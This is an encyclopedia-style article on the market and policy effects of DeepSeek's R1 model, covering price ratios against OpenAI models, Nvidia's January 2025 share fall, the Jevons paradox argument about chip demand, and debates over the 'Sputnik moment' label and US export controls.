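| Date | OpenAI model and output price | DeepSeek model and output price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, $60 | R1, $2.19 | 27 |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini, $4.40 | R1, $2.19 | 2 |
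| June 2025 | o3, $8 | R1, $2.19 | 3.7 |
| May 2026 (CAISI's comparison) | GPT-5.4 mini, $4.50 | V4 Pro, $3.48 | 1.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, $1.20 (set in July) | V4.1-Flash, $0.60 off-peak, $1.20 peak | 2 or 1 |

The pairs are not equally matched in ability, and most of the later rows use one of OpenAI's cheaper models, while in January 2025 o1 was the most capable model it sold to developers. The old gap could still appear in a comparison with an expensive flagship. Just before the August increase, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared V4 Flash's price of 28 cents with the $25 that the American company Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, a ratio of 89, and described the two models as close on difficult coding tests. At the new prices, the ratio was 19 at peak hours and 38 off-peak. American customers mostly paid the off-peak price,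 because the peak hours listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* follow the Chinese working day, which falls in the evening and at night in the United States.

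## The "Sputnik moment" and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, on Monday 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to R1, four days before OpenAI narrowed the price gap with o3-mini. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. The previous record was Nvidia's $279 billion loss on a day in September 2024. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) gives $593.7 billion, probably because of a slightly different share count.

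The record still seems to stand. The closest later loss came on 20 November 2026, when Nvidia fell 14%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026) called this a "record wipeout" in its headline, but Nvidia lost $492.8 billion in market value that day, according to *市值一夜蒸发近5000亿美元！英伟达遭遇重挫 黄仁勋回归变数加大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

### Why it took a week

Investors had two months' notice of R1. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of R1 and claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics tests. The preview scored 52.5% on AIME against o1-preview's 44.6%, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, but it was behind on three of the six tests DeepSeek reported.

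V3 followed on 25 December, when DeepSeek posted its parameters online without an announcement. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that V3 already ranked second on a code-editing leaderboard, behind o1 at high effort. DeepSeek published V3's training cost the same week.

Nvidia's shares rose on balance over the four trading days after R1's release on 20 January, when US exchanges were closed for a holiday. This follows from figures in Ehsan (2026), *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*. The worst five-session loss around the crash was 15.89%, less than the 16.97% that the shares lost on 27 January alone, so the four sessions before that day must have produced a gain.

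Many more people heard of DeepSeek over the following weekend. Its app had been available since 10 January, and on 27 January it overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, as Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported. Downloads rose from about a million on Friday to 2.6 million by Monday morning, according to Economy Middle East. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The stock exchanges were closed for the weekend, so investors could not sell their shares until Monday.

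Johnston (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, thought that R1 and the app had made investors notice V3's efficiency a month after its release. He also suggested that many people were impressed because they had only used free chatbots. OpenAI kept its reasoning models for paying customers, so a free app with a reasoning model looked like a bigger advance than it was. The contrast with American spending probably added to the reaction. In the same week as R1's release, the White House had unveiled Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

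### The argument against Nvidia

The case for selling Nvidia had four steps:

1. R1 is as capable as o1.
2. Its low price shows that such models are cheap to make and run.
3. If models are cheap to make and run, AI companies will buy fewer chips.
4. Nvidia will therefore earn less, and its shares are worth less.

A model almost as good as o1 at a twenty-seventh of the price would have been just as worrying as one that matched it, and R1 was at least that good on mathematics and programming problems.

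Coverage confused R1's price with its cost. Windows Central's *DeepSeek's ultra-cost-effective AI causes NVIDIA to suffer* reported that R1 "claims superior performance to OpenAI's technology at just 3% of the cost". DeepSeek had claimed equal performance, and the 3%, which should have been closer to 4%, is a ratio of list prices. Barchart attributed the crash to a model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. Sinofsky and Casado's *DeepSeek* (2025) also gave R1 "an alleged $5.6m cost". That figure was the cost of V3's final training run and had been public since December.

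The training cost and the price of using the model have different implications for chip demand. A company pays for training once, while the cost of serving a model grows with every question customers ask. A cheap training run suggests that developers need fewer chips to make a model, and a low price suggests, at most, that they need fewer chips per answer. Chip demand also depends on how many answers people will want, which neither figure measures.

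Some people thought DeepSeek was lying about all of it. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla accused the company of faking low costs to justify a price that would ruin its American competitors, in a post that appears in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025). Later evidence contradicted him. R1 was cheap to run, so investors were roughly right about costs, though they often relied on the wrong number.

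### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

The third step is the weak one. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people had found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Whether it happens depends on how strongly buyers respond to price.

Suppose the computing needed for a task falls by a factor of $k$, and the price falls with it. If the number of tasks then grows by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, the total computing changes by

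$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Total demand for computing rises if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. If cost falls tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, people run about 32 times as many tasks and need about three times as much computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, they run about three times as many tasks and need only a third of the computing. The investors who sold were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1, or on a slow response.

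The companies involved all argued that demand for computing power would stay strong, which was obviously in their interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model", especially for its price, but promised that OpenAI would release better ones and said that computing power mattered more than ever. Nvidia praised R1 as "an excellent AI advancement" and added that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft cited Jevons by name.

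ARC Prize, which does not sell chips or computing, made a more detailed argument two days after the crash. It said that reasoning models let customers pay for more computing to get a more reliable answer, and that unreliability was the main thing stopping businesses from using AI agents. In its earlier tests, a preview of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of the puzzles at about $20 each. A more expensive setting solved 87.5%, using 57 million tokens and about $3,400 per puzzle. R1 used 6,000 tokens per puzzle. Few customers would pay $3,400 for a puzzle, but many more would if the price fell a hundredfold. ARC Prize also expected developers to use cheap reasoning to generate new training data, which would take still more computing. It predicted further "market corrections" as investors understood this.

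Investors had some reason to sell. Nvidia's largest customers were buying chips because they believed that only a few companies could compete in AI and that those companies would make enormous profits. Hetzner noted that R1 put this belief in doubt, since anyone could now build on a published model of nearly the same quality. If AI became a cheap commodity, people could use far more of it while the companies that bought the chips earned too little to keep buying. Johnston expected demand for chips to hold up but thought buyers might want a different mix.

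Sellers didn't have to be confident that any of this would happen. An investor who came to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half its price should have been willing to pay about 17% less, which is the size of the fall. But most of the relevant facts had been public for a month, so it is hard to explain why investors would have changed their estimates only then.

The forecast that cheaper models would mean fewer chips was badly wrong for the next two years, as Nvidia's sales rose. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

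This is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than it looks, because models also became much more capable over those two years, which would have raised demand at any price. Some of the spending was also made in expectation of future revenue. Croucher cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the big American cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in, and borrowed much of the difference. Nvidia had also invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centers. If those customers never earn the money back, the worry about their profits will prove correct, though early.

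Investors have had similar scares since. The closest repeat came in July 2026, when technology shares sold off after Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a new Kimi model. In November 2026 journalists mainly used the "DeepSeek shock" as a comparison for new falls in Nvidia's shares. Sen (2026) compared it with the fall on 5 November in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*, and Phillips (2026) compared it with the fall on 20 November in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*. Ehsan compared five-session periods and found the newer slump larger, with Nvidia losing 18.3% in the five sessions to 10 November 2026, against 15.9% in January 2025.

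Cheap Chinese models had little to do with that slump. Ehsan attributed the first days of the fall to an investigation concerning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to reports that Nvidia hardware had reached Chinese companies, and to high inflation. Phillips linked the fall on 20 November to a report that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting. By that evening the company was worth $3.03 trillion, or about $125 a share. An investor who had bought at the close on 27 January 2025 was still slightly ahead, but one who had bought a trading day earlier had lost about 12%.

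### Whether R1 was a Sputnik moment

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment could mean that a rival had reached a milestone before the United States, or only that a rival had usefully alarmed the country.

The Sputnik comparison is poor if it means that DeepSeek was first to build this kind of model. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up about four months after Sputnik, so on timing R1 looks more like Explorer. OpenAI had also announced o3, the successor to o1, in December, before R1 came out.

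Hetzner nevertheless wrote that R1 suggested China had caught up and might be about to overtake the United States. Johnston disagreed. He thought neither V3 nor R1 was "a new frontier" in capability, and both handled only text while the leading American companies had models that also worked with images. He also saw no sudden shift, because Chinese companies had been improving for years. They already had strong video generators, and within days of R1's release Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max, a model it claimed had better scores. Those years of improvement make January 2025 less of a turning point, but they hardly suggest that the American lead was safe.

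The second sense holds up better. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, pointed out that Sputnik itself did little except beep, and mattered because it frightened the United States into a crash program that put people on the Moon by 1969. Rampell is a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, which invests in start-ups that stand to gain from cheap, open models. Donald Trump took a similar line on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, reported that he called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that cheaper methods could be good for the country. A year later, Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called the release a "Sputnik Moment" that had "sputtered", though he thought it had taught people something.

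R1 was new in three ways. It had open weights despite being this close to the best models, it was very cheap, and it came from a Chinese company working under US chip restrictions. The open weights fit the Sputnik analogy worst because they let Americans use the technology themselves. Within weeks, US companies including Microsoft and Perplexity were offering DeepSeek's models to their customers.

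### What it meant for export controls

The Sputnik comparison had political force largely because the US had restricted chip exports to China. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 the government barred that too. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

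Critics thought this showed that the controls had failed. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had upended widely held views about how well they worked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Aussienomics, went further, arguing that the controls "may even have had paradoxical effects" because the chip shortage had perhaps forced Chinese developers to become more efficient.

That may be true, and DeepSeek did work hard to get more out of limited hardware. But it had been working on efficiency since at least V2, in May 2024, and any company that pays for its own computing has reason to do so. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have made with unlimited access to better chips. The case is also a poor test of the stricter 2023 rules, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for several months before those rules took effect.

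Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that week that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the rate at which AI was getting cheaper across the industry. He wrote that the leading companies would put the savings into larger models and would soon need millions of chips, so restricting China's supply mattered more than before. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits from such a policy. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Johnston thought the interruptions to DeepSeek's service after its app became popular, which the company blamed on cyberattacks, might also be a sign of a chip shortage.

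The arguments against export controls and against Nvidia's shares both depend on the assumption that a company can now stay near the frontier without many chips. Anyone who thinks the sell-off was a mistake because demand for computing keeps growing should also expect a chip shortage to hold Chinese developers back. Nvidia's sales since then support the view that demand keeps growing, at least among companies that are free to buy as many chips as they can afford.
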